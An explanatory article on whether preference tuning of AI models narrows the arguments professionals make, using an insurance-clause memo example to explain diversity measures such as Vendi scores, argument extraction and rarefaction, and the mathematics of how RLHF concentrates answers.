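# Do Preference-Tuned AI Models Narrow the Range of Arguments Professionals Make? The Evidence and How to Measure It

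## What it would mean for a profession's arguments to narrow

Lawyers, judges, consultants and scientists now draft with large language models. The later stages of training push these models towards answers that people prefer, which tends to make a model's answers to the same question more alike. Researchers call it homogenization when texts by different people become more alike in style, ideas or arguments. Narrowing is a more specific change, in which a group of people makes fewer distinct arguments on the same question or uses them less evenly.

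Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) wrote an insurance case for an experiment in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*. A homeowner's policy covers "Wind Damage", defined as damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph. A wind above that speed drives lake waves into the house, and the waves damage the roof. The case is difficult because "from" fits both a direct and an indirect cause.

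Suppose forty lawyers at one firm each write a memo on whether the policy covers the loss. Working unaided, fourteen argue that the wind itself must strike the house, and eleven that an unbroken chain of causes is enough. Seven argue that the clause is ambiguous, so a court should read it against the insurer. Five rely on what a policyholder would reasonably expect, two on how the insurer has paid similar claims, and one on how the policy treats flooding. Now suppose all forty use the same AI assistant, and thirty argue for the chain of causes, eight for ambiguity and two for a direct strike. Each memo may be better than the one its author would have written unaided, but the firm now has three arguments instead of six. The range would also have narrowed if all six arguments still appeared but thirty-five lawyers had chosen the same one.

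Some experimental evidence supports the improvement in single memos. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial with about 100 upper-level law students, in which those who used AI to synthesise legal materials improved their work by 50% to 70%. When all the students later revised a memo with AI, weaker drafts often got better and stronger ones sometimes got worse, so it is optimistic to assume that all forty lawyers would gain. A grader who scores memos one at a time would record the gain but would not notice the missing readings.

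The lawyers would probably not notice either. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) asked laypeople and judges about insurance terms on which courts had disagreed. One question was whether "pollution" had caused a lung disease in workers who inhaled contaminated sand. Of 60 laypeople, 27 said yes, 25 said no and 8 could not decide. The 33 judges who answered were more uniform, with 20 saying no, 4 saying yes and 9 undecided. But the four who said yes guessed, on average, that about 70% of judges would agree with them, when 12% did. Waldon and colleagues recruited 1,380 people for a larger replication, and participants overestimated agreement on the disputed cases by about 15 percentage points.

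American courts generally admit outside evidence to interpret a contract only when its wording is ambiguous, and they read ambiguous insurance terms against the insurer. Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat disagreement among courts as a sign of ambiguity, though courts are split on whether to do so. If forty lawyers who share an assistant all read a clause the same way, it will look clear. Lawyers have good reasons to want some consistency, but agreement from a shared drafting tool is weak evidence of what a clause means.

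### How developers turn a text predictor into an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training is all the training that developers then apply to make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a model of each kind continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The assistant model Tülu 3 405B gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

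It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers to instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that InstructGPT, an early assistant model, used roughly 13,000 human-written examples. Modern systems often use millions, some written by other models.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which people compare several answers to the same prompt and rank them. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like an answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected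 answers. In either method, another AI model can replace the human judges. When people do the ranking, they may be few and unrepresentative, and those who rank answers about contract clauses may not be lawyers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the limitations of RLHF.

Many current models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Most disputes over an ambiguous clause have no checkable answer, so the example answers and the preference judgements probably matter more for legal interpretation.

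Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, though he rejects the view that post-training as a whole is superficial. If preference tuning changed only tone and layout, the forty memos might sound alike but still make six different arguments.

### Wording, style, ideas and arguments

Wording is the choice of words and phrases. Style includes the writing's complexity, formality and tone. Ideas are the points a writer raises, such as the rule that courts read ambiguous insurance policies against the insurer. An argument is the claim a writer defends and the reasons she gives for it. Two memos can raise the same rule but make different arguments, one using it to win coverage and the other explaining why it does not apply.

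Variety of wording can increase while variety of meaning decreases. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 before and after post-training. They measured variety of wording and semantic distance, which is how far apart two texts are in meaning, as computed from numerical representations of them. On story-writing prompts, the wording score of one assistant version rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while average semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A firm that searched its memos only for repeated phrases could miss a change like this. The effect on wording also varies by task. According to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), preference tuning reduced variety of words and syntax in programming tasks and increased it in creative writing.

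Writing style can become more uniform while the meaning stays largely the same. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish human texts from before ChatGPT's release. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, yet 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to their originals. Because the prompts asked for polishing, the result provides little evidence about what happens when a lawyer asks an assistant what to argue. A high similarity score also shows only that the gist survived, so a rewrite could score well and still lose a qualification that a legal argument depends on.

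Semantic distance is an imperfect measure of how much arguments differ, because opposite conclusions can share a topic and most of their words, as in "The policy covers this loss" and "the policy does not cover this loss." On a set of prompts about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that semantic distance fell by 78% in one line of Olmo 3 models, but the answers still contradicted one another on balance in a separate test for logical contradiction. They could not determine whether the model was expressing several positions or was incoherent.

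A profession's arguments can narrow even when its conclusions stay evenly divided. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an essay's main argument, the overall claim it defends, from its sub-arguments, the reasons, evidence and qualifications that support that claim. The paper compared essays by people and by models on the same public debates. When the models were told to vary their answers, 49.6% of their essays on two-sided questions supported the proposition, compared with 49.7% of the human essays. A typical model still produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that the human writers made. Forty memos could likewise divide evenly for and against coverage but use only two arguments between them.

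### One writer, many writers, and an institution over time

A lawyer who asks an assistant for ten readings of the wind clause may consider more readings than she would have found alone. If her thirty-nine colleagues receive the same ten, the firm's range of readings can shrink while each lawyer's grows. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) cites experiments on creative ideas that found this pattern. People who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but different participants' ideas were more alike.

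The range of arguments should narrow most when professionals all face the same question. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reviews a finding that preference tuning reduces variety more among repeated answers to a single prompt than across answers to different prompts. Forty lawyers asking a model about the same clause are closer to the single-prompt case, though they will not all phrase their requests the same way. A firm whose lawyers work on unrelated matters might see a much smaller effect.

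Measuring how an institution's variety changes over time requires a record from before people began using the models. Sourati and colleagues tracked writing complexity month by month from 2018 and found that research abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT appeared, and did so faster afterwards. Without the earlier data, an observer would have attributed the whole trend to the models. An institution's range can also narrow without any individual arguing differently, for instance when the few lawyers who argued for rare readings retire.

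### The general argument, and the four claims it needs

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that groups reason better when their members differ in language, perspective and ways of solving problems. Language models learn patterns from text that over-represents some populations, and training favours frequent patterns over rare ones. Hundreds of millions of people rely on a few such models and absorb the common patterns into their writing. Later models train on that writing, which reinforces those patterns. The researchers grant that variety makes coordination harder and that some standardization helps, but they expect unchecked homogenization to weaken collective intelligence.

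The journal labels the article "Opinion", and Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a notice from the authors' university, also calls it an opinion paper. The article reviews earlier studies, including the authors' own work on writing complexity, and reports no new experiments. Its evidence is more direct for language than for reasoning. Much of the evidence on reasoning concerns how models behave or how people perform on creative tasks, and the article does not test the arguments of a working profession. The cause is also an open question. Sourati and colleagues attribute much of the problem to text prediction itself and say preference tuning amplifies it. If they are right, writing with a base model should homogenize people's work too.

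Applied to a profession, the worry depends on four claims:

1. Preference tuning narrows the range of answers a model gives.
2. People who write with such a model produce a narrower range of text between them.
3. The narrowing reaches professionals' arguments and not only their style.
4. Institutions then fix the narrowed range in place.

Theory can explain why tuning should narrow a model, but the direct evidence comes from giving the same prompts to a base model and its post-trained descendants. Olmo 3 suits this comparison because its developers released a version of the model after each training stage. In one line of Olmo 3 models, Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the loss of diversity occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning, so the first claim may name the wrong stage for some models. By contrast, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated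 Content* found that post-trained models were more diverse in meaning than base models after accounting for validity, because they produced so many more valid answers. A law firm has reason to consider validity too, since it loses nothing useful when a model omits a reading that no competent court would entertain.

Randomised experiments with writers bear on the second claim. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 writers produce short argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with a version tuned on human feedback. The two models contributed similar shares of the text. Essays written with the tuned model were more alike and contained fewer distinct key points than essays written alone, while the base model had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that text prediction alone does not cause the narrowing, at least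 for models of that generation, which continued sentences rather than holding a conversation.

Testing the third claim requires identifying the arguments in professionals' own documents and comparing work done with and without a model. Kim and colleagues measured arguments directly, but in essays on public debates that models wrote alone, with no professional to reject or rework the draft. Surveys of lawyers can show how many use an assistant and for what, but not whether the range of arguments has changed.

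The fourth claim is that the narrowing becomes entrenched, meaning that it persists even if people stop using the model that caused it. This might happen if a firm turned assisted memos into templates and trained new lawyers on them. Selection could add to the effect. Kim and colleagues found that automated evaluators built to predict human preferences favoured common arguments, and a supervising partner may favour them too. Evidence of entrenchment has to come from records over several years, and Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani list the lack of such long-term studies, and whether the changes are irreversible, among their open questions. A firm could test for entrenchment on a small scale by taking the assistant away from some of its forty lawyers and seeing whether the three missing readings come back.

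## How the range of arguments in a set of texts is measured

Suppose a firm wants to know whether the range of its lawyers' arguments has narrowed since they got an AI assistant. It compares ten memos on the wind clause from before with ten from after. In the earlier set, six memos each make their own argument, and the other four form two pairs, with each pair sharing an argument. In the later set, seven memos share one argument and the other three each make their own.

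Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, follow an older framework that splits diversity into three components. Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. In the firm's memos, variety falls from eight arguments to four. Balance falls too, because one argument now accounts for seven memos. Disparity could rise or fall, depending on how different the four arguments in the later set are from one another. Most measures in use reflect a mixture of these components, and some mainly reflect wording.

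### Distinct words and phrases

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Dividing the number of distinct n-grams in a set of texts by the total number gives a score that is high when the texts rarely repeat a phrase. This ratio falls as texts get longer, because any long text reuses common phrases. Karouzos and colleagues therefore use a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

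EAD = D / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

Here D is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words), C is the total number of n-grams, and V is the number of possible n-grams. The denominator is the average number of distinct n-grams that C random draws would produce if every n-gram were equally likely. The researchers average the result over n-grams of one to five words.

A firm can use counts like these to detect when its memos start to share stock phrases, but texts can score as more diverse when their arguments are more alike. "The policy covers this loss" and "the policy does not cover this loss" contain ten two-word runs, of which eight are distinct, so the simple ratio is 0.8. If the second sentence is instead "the insurer must pay for this damage", all ten are distinct and the ratio is 1.0, even though the two sentences now agree. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link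 Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that language models make the wording of college application essays more varied and their ideas more alike.

### Distance in meaning

Semantic distance should handle paraphrases better. An embedding model represents each text as a vector, a list of numbers, and the distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The most common summary of a set of n texts is the average over all its pairs:

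Mean pairwise distance = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

The mean distance between texts does not show how they are grouped. Suppose ten memos form two groups of five, with the memos identical within each group and completely dissimilar across groups. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have a distance of 1 and 20 have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.56. Ten memos that each lie 0.56 from every other have the same mean, but they may contain ten positions, while the first set contains only two.

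The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), separates these cases. It starts from a table K holding the similarity of every pair of texts, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely dissimilar. Dividing K by n and computing its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that add up to 1 and work rather like the shares of separate themes in the set. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

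Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical and one eigenvalue is 1, to n, when all n texts are completely dissimilar and every eigenvalue is 1/n. Two memos with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as about 1.4 memos. The two blocs of five identical memos score 2 and the ten moderately different memos score 6, though it is debatable whether the second set has three times the range. Real texts are never quite identical, so small differences in phrasing can raise the score.

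*Vendi Information Gain* (2025) gives a general form of the score with an adjustable order, q. The formula above is the case q = 1. Higher values of q give more weight to the dominant themes, and at q = 2 the score simplifies to 1/Σλᵢ².

Su and colleagues tested 21 measures based on embeddings. They built series of datasets in which only variety, only balance or only disparity changed, then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets in the right order, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect ranking. On sentences from Wikipedia, Graph Entropy averaged 0.88 across the three components and the Vendi score averaged 0.77. The correlation for mean pairwise distance was roughly half what it had been on artificial data, and the researchers advise against using it. No measure responded to only one component, so a fall in a firm's Vendi score would not show whether its lawyers had stopped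 making some arguments or were still making them all but relying mostly on one.

Mean pairwise distance is also the most popular measure. Karouzos and colleagues used it to measure the falls in semantic distance they report for Olmo 3. Their Vendi scores also fell, so their main result does not depend on the weaker measure.

### Contradictions between texts

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier estimates whether one statement implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A simple diversity score gives each pair of texts +1 for a contradiction, −1 for an implication and 0 otherwise, then averages over the pairs. The score should distinguish "covers" from "does not cover", which other measures may rate as similar.

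Classifiers that detect whether two texts contradict each other are less useful for finding differences in reasoning than differences in conclusions. Two memos may both conclude that an insurance policy covers a loss, one because of an unbroken chain of causes and the other because of the rule on ambiguous terms. Because the memos don't contradict each other, a classifier that relies on their conclusions may label them as agreeing. Many of these classifiers were also trained on pairs of single sentences, so a firm would do better to apply them to one-sentence statements of each memo's conclusion than to whole memos.

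Errors can also raise the contradiction score. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in one line of Olmo 3 models on grade-school math problems, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while semantic distance stayed the same. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. They attribute the rise to a wider assortment of wrong answers. In legal memos, a higher score could come from richer disagreement or from more lawyers misreading the policy.

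### Extracting and matching arguments

To measure arguments directly, an analyst must first turn each text into a list of claims. Kim and colleagues measured the arguments in their essays on public debates in four steps: extract the arguments, label how much each pair overlaps, group matching ones, and count. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the arguments and labelled the overlap.

The model lists each essay's main argument and its sub-arguments, typically four or five. One of the researchers checked these lists by hand for 30 of the human essays. All 30 main arguments matched the essays, all 134 sub-arguments were in the text, and the model missed no substantive sub-argument.

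The model then compares every pair of main arguments from the same debate and labels the pair "equivalent", "strong overlap", "weak overlap" or "different". It compares sub-arguments in the same way. Kim and colleagues treat the first two labels as a match and the last two as no match. Two essays on seafood received "strong overlap" because both argued for shifting demand towards less damaging species, though one also argued for regulation and transparency. Two essays on vegan diets received "weak overlap". One argued that a well-planned vegan diet is healthy for most people, and the other that biological differences make it unsuitable for some.

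To validate the labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 pairs of main arguments. They chose the same one of the four labels for 72% of pairs, and agreed on match or no match for 90%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.61 for the four-way labels and 0.80 for match or no match. The model agreed with each researcher on 93% of the match-or-no-match decisions, but on the four-way labels it agreed with one researcher only 69% of the time and the other only 63%. The match-or-no-match decision is reliable enough to build measures on, at least for essays of this kind, but the reliability of the four-way labels is doubtful.

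Even a 7% disagreement rate is a problem for small samples. Ten memos make 45 pairs, so the model and a lawyer might disagree on about three of them. The firm's earlier set has only two matching pairs. One false match between two of its six unique memos would lower the count of distinct arguments from eight to seven. With so few memos, a lawyer should check every pair.

Grouping matched arguments can also make the count of distinct arguments too low. The usual method links all matching pairs and treats each connected set as a single argument. This is accurate only if A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. Kim and colleagues tested this on sub-arguments and found that A matched C directly in only 64% of such cases. A chain of loose matches can therefore merge arguments that a lawyer would keep apart.

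The results also depend on how strict a match has to be. Among essays with the same main argument, 41% of human sub-arguments and 9% of the models' were unique when strong overlap counted as a match. When only equivalent pairs counted, the figures were 95% and 61%. The gap between people and models hardly changed, but a unique rate means little unless the analyst also reports the threshold for a match.

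The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of arguments. Kim and colleagues had the model judge 294,765 pairs of sub-arguments for about $300. Forty memos with five sub-arguments each would produce 19,500 pairs between different memos, which would cost around $20 to judge at the same rate. For a firm, the larger cost would be the time lawyers spend checking the labels.

### Counting the arguments in ten memos

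After grouping the matching arguments, the firm can count the distinct ones. The earlier memos contain 8 (6 + 2), and the later memos contain 4 (3 + 1).

That count treats an argument in one memo the same as an argument in seven. The effective number of arguments takes concentration into account:

Effective number = 1 / Σpᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of memos that make argument i. In the earlier set, six arguments have a share of 0.1 and two have a share of 0.2. The sum of squares is 6 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.14, and 1/0.14 is 7.1. In the later set, one argument has a share of 0.7 and three have a share of 0.1. The sum is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52, and 1/0.52 is 1.9. The later memos are as concentrated as a set with about two equally common arguments. The reciprocal of the sum equals the Vendi score at q = 2 when similarity is either 0 or 1, because the eigenvalues then equal the shares.

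The unique rate is the share of arguments that nobody else in a sample of a given size repeats. Kim and colleagues calculate it as

Uₘ = (1/N) × Σ [C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)]

where N is the number of arguments in the group, m is the sample size, dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction inside the sum is the probability that argument i has no match in a random sample of m that includes it.

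For the ten memos and samples of five, the denominator is C(9, 4) = 126. A memo with no match contributes 1, and a memo with one match contributes C(8, 4)/126 = 70/126, or about 0.56. The earlier set has six memos with no match and four with one match, so its unique rate is (6 + 4 × 0.56)/10 = 0.82. In the later set, each of the seven similar memos differs from only three others, so any sample of five that includes it also includes a match, and it contributes 0. The other three memos contribute 1 each, so the unique rate is 3/10 = 0.30.

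None of these numbers reveals whether a particular argument has disappeared. Coverage does, because it compares the texts with a reference list:

Coverage = listed arguments that appear at least once / all arguments on the list

The list might come from memos written before people began using the assistant, or from experts and published decisions. Arguments missing from the list do not count, however good they are. A set of texts can have little repetition and still have poor coverage, as one model's essays did in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

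The measures can give very different results, as the forty lawyers from the opening example show. In the table, the unaided lawyers make six different arguments, made by 14, 11, 7, 5, 2 and 1 of them. The lawyers with the assistant make three, made by 30, 8 and 2 of them. In the third column, all six arguments still appear, but thirty-five lawyers make the same one.

| Measure | Unaided | Three arguments left | Six left, one dominant |
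|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct arguments | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Coverage of the original six | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Effective number | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Unique rate, samples of 5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Unique rate, all 40 memos | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Neither the number of distinct arguments nor the coverage reflects the change in the third column. The unique rate across all forty memos rises in that column because five lawyers, instead of one, make an argument that no one else makes. In samples of five memos, the unique rate falls, as expected. A firm would need to measure at least the effective number and coverage, and should choose a small sample size for the unique rate before it sees the results.

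### Samples of different sizes

Firms will rarely have equal numbers of memos from the two periods. A larger set usually contains more distinct arguments and also more repetition, even when nobody has changed how they argue. The earlier ten memos have a unique rate of 0.60 when all ten are included and 0.82 when only five are sampled. Comparing all ten old memos with five new ones could therefore make a firm look more varied when it hasn't changed.

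Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in catches of different sizes. Their solution, rarefaction, is to calculate how many species a smaller catch of standard size would contain on average. For arguments, the formula is

Expected distinct arguments in m memos = Σ [1 − C(N − nₖ, m) / C(N, m)]

where nₖ is the number of memos that make argument k. Five memos drawn from the earlier set would contain 4.6 distinct arguments on average, and five from the later set would contain 2.5. The m in the unique rate does the same job. For main arguments, Kim and colleagues set it to five, or to the number of human essays in the debate if there were fewer.

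Rarefaction makes two samples comparable but cannot recover arguments missing from both. Ten memos can never yield an effective number above ten, even if the profession makes hundreds of arguments, so small samples may understate a loss of variety.

If matching arguments are grouped correctly, the unique rate at sample size m is the probability that the m-th memo adds an argument the others lack. Moon, Green and Kushlev apply a similar idea to college admissions essays in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*. Their diversity growth rate is the amount of new content each additional essay adds to a collection.

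*Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content*, an early analysis notebook by Moon, Kronthal and colleagues (2024), shows one way to calculate the growth rate. The researchers repeatedly drew random sets of 2 to 34 essays and computed a semantic diversity score for each set. They subtracted the average score of a single essay and fitted the remainder against the logarithm of the number of essays. The slope of this fit is the growth rate, which was 0.59 for a random sample of human essays and 0.04 for GPT-4 essays.

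The published comparison found that the gap between people and the model widened as the collection grew, so a team of five lawyers might notice little change while a large firm or a whole profession lost a great deal of variety in its arguments. The growth rate is only as reliable as the semantic score used to calculate it, and a rise in that score is not a count of new ideas. A firm that has already extracted the arguments from its memos can measure growth directly by plotting the expected number of distinct arguments against the number of memos.

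### Separating lost arguments from lost mistakes

Some of the variety in the earlier memos may have come from errors. Researchers can account for this with quality-filtered diversity, which means measuring diversity once among all the texts and again among only the acceptable ones. Karouzos and colleagues did this on tasks with checkable answers, using mean pairwise distance. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Most of the variety lost on the programming problems was therefore in wrong answers.

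The wind clause has no answer key, so experienced lawyers would have to judge which readings are arguable, ideally without knowing which memos an AI assistant helped to write. Suppose they reject two readings that each appear only once in the earlier set, because those readings ignore the policy's definition of wind damage, and accept every reading in the later set. The number of arguable readings then falls from six to four, rather than from eight to four.

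An automated filter could remove the uncommon arguments that a firm is trying to count, because automated evaluators tend to favour common ones. When Kim and colleagues tested human essays, two reward models favoured common arguments in 75% and 67% of debates, and a language model that scored argument quality did so in 62%. Common arguments may be better on average, but the study had no independent measure of quality to check this. Even if they are, a firm that filtered its memos this way could not tell whether a narrow range of arguments came from the memos or from the filter.

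Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, found that the choice of measures can make diversity and quality appear to conflict. When they measured diversity as variety of vocabulary and scored quality with a reward model, GPT-4o's more diverse answers scored much worse. The conflict nearly disappeared when they counted differences relevant to each task and graded quality against a checklist written for each prompt.

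### Choosing which differences to count

Jain and colleagues argue that no single measure of diversity suits every task. Solutions to a mathematics problem can usefully vary in method but should reach the same answer. For advice or opinions, variety of viewpoint matters, and for a question with one correct answer no variety is desirable. They set out eight categories of task, including these, and define a meaningful difference separately for each.

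Legal questions fall into several of these categories. If a policy gives the insured 30 days to report a loss, it is good for forty memos on the deadline to be identical. On the wind clause, the firm may care about variety in the conclusions, in the reasons for the same conclusion, or in the authorities cited for the same reason. It has to decide which before measuring, because a set of memos can become less varied in one respect and more varied in another.

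To test the approach, Jain and colleagues recruited 22 people to judge 105 pairs of answers. Half of the participants simply decided whether the two answers were meaningfully different. The judgements of language models given the definition for each category correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for semantic distance and 0.63 for variety of vocabulary.

The advantage was less consistent on open-ended tasks. For creative writing, the three model judges scored from 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for semantic distance, and people also agreed with one another less. Each category had only 15 pairs, so these differences are uncertain. The researchers left out the mathematics category because their participants lacked the training to judge it. Laypeople would have the same trouble with legal reasoning, so lawyers should provide the human judgements used to validate a legal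 measure.

### Whether the measures work on legal readings

Embeddings probably can't reliably separate memos that argue for a direct strike by the wind from memos that argue for a chain of causes, because the two will share most of their vocabulary. The benchmark by Su and colleagues used Wikipedia topics as its categories, so a measure could do well by telling sentences about prisons from sentences about mathematics, without having to distinguish opposing claims about one topic. The benchmark also used single sentences, and the researchers leave open whether the results apply to whole documents.

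The results also depend on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model, and strong on balance but weak on variety with another. A model built to represent style failed to track differences in meaning, as the researchers expected. A firm faces the opposite risk, that a model meant to represent meaning also responds to style. If an assistant makes everyone's prose more uniform, the measured semantic distance between memos could fall even though their arguments have not changed.

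A firm can test for both problems cheaply. A lawyer writes each of the two readings of a clause twice, once in plain language and once in the style of a formal opinion. A valid measure should place the two versions of one reading closer together than two different readings in the same style. If the measure fails this test on several clauses, the firm should not use it to track arguments.

Somewhat stronger evidence supports using language models as judges. Kim and colleagues' validation set included two essays on carbon trading, one calling it ineffective and unfair and the other calling it the only feasible policy. The model and the human annotators both labelled the pair "different", despite the shared subject and terms. However, these essays openly contradict each other, while rival readings of a legal clause can differ by a single qualification. Kim and colleagues caution that their findings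 may not transfer to legal reasoning.

The judge is also a preference-tuned model, so it could share the bias it is supposed to measure. Kim and colleagues found a preference for common arguments in judgements of which essay is better, but a model with that preference could still correctly recognise whether two arguments match. In the study by Jain and colleagues, GPT-4o judged pairs of its own answers and agreed with people about as well as models from two other developers did. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small and consisted mostly of everyday prompts.

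Extraction is probably the step more prone to error. A model asked to summarise an unusual argument in one sentence may restate it as the most similar familiar one. If this happened equally often in both sets of memos, it would lower both scores, and the comparison would still roughly show the change. But it may happen more often with the earlier memos, written without AI, because lawyers can mention an unusual argument only in a qualification or leave it implicit. Those memos would then look less varied than they were, and the firm would underestimate how much variety it had lost.

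Kim and colleagues checked extraction in detail only on human essays, and they did not report separate error rates for matching human and model arguments. A firm should have lawyers check a sample of memos from each period, without telling them which period each memo comes from, and compare the model's error rates across periods. If the rates differ, the firm can correct for the difference or have lawyers extract the arguments themselves, which takes a few days for twenty memos.

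## Why preference tuning should concentrate a model's answers

If a firm's memos have become less varied, one possible cause is how developers trained the assistant. When a modest majority of raters, the people who compare answers, prefer one answer to another, preference tuning under common settings should make the model give the preferred answer almost every time.

### What the training maximises

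Preference tuning starts from a reference model, usually the version that supervised fine-tuning produced. In RLHF, developers train a new model to maximise

Average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the new model's answers, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to answer y. The divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities match for every answer. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift. Developers include this penalty because a model trained on reward alone can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.

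The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see where the formula comes from, imagine moving a little probability from answer B to answer A. The average reward changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B). The penalty changes in proportion to β × (ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)]). At the optimum the two changes cancel, so

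π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

DPO has the same optimum.

### How 60/40 becomes 98/2

Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a memo that argues for an unbroken chain of causes (A) to one that argues for a direct strike by the wind (B). A's reward is then higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

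If the reference model is equally likely to answer A or B, the tuned model's odds of A over B are 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, so the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, the same split as the raters. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58, so it answers A about 98% of the time and B about 2%. If forty lawyers each asked the first model once, about sixteen would receive B. If they asked the second, there is roughly an even chance that none would receive B.

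*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the tuned model would give answer A, again starting from equal odds.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
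| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When raters are evenly split, the two rewards are equal and the exponential factors cancel. Tuning then leaves the reference model's mix of answers unchanged at any β, so a 70/30 mix stays 70/30. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a tuned model would nearly always choose the same one of two synonyms even when people have no strong preference between them. By their formula, a 51/49 preference has that effect at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.1.

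The same calculation works for more than two answers if p is the share of raters who like an answer best. Suppose raters' favourite readings of the wind clause split 14, 11, 7, 5, 2 and 1, as the forty unaided lawyers did, and the reference model gives all six readings equal odds. At β = 0.1, the tuned model gives the most popular reading 92% of the time, the second 8%, and the third about nine times in 10,000 answers. The effective number of arguments is 1.2, compared with 4.0 among the lawyers.

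Tuning can also make answers more varied if raters prefer something the reference model rarely writes. Suppose the reference model argues for A only 10% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A. At β = 0.2, the tuned model would argue for A 46% of the time, a much more even split. At β = 0.1, it would argue for A 86.5% of the time.

### Whether the drift penalty causes the loss

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty because a single setting, β, controls the strength of both its terms. The penalty equals a cross-entropy term, which discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model, minus an entropy term, which encourages the new model to spread its probability over many answers. When developers lower β so that the model can learn more from the raters, they also weaken the incentive for variety.

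Other researchers think the penalty slows the loss of diversity. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward pushes the model to narrow its answers, and the penalty only opposes that push. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the extreme case, in which a model trained with no penalty should always give the majority's answer even when its raters split 51/49. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty, while adding one preserved some of the base model's diversity but lowered training accuracy.

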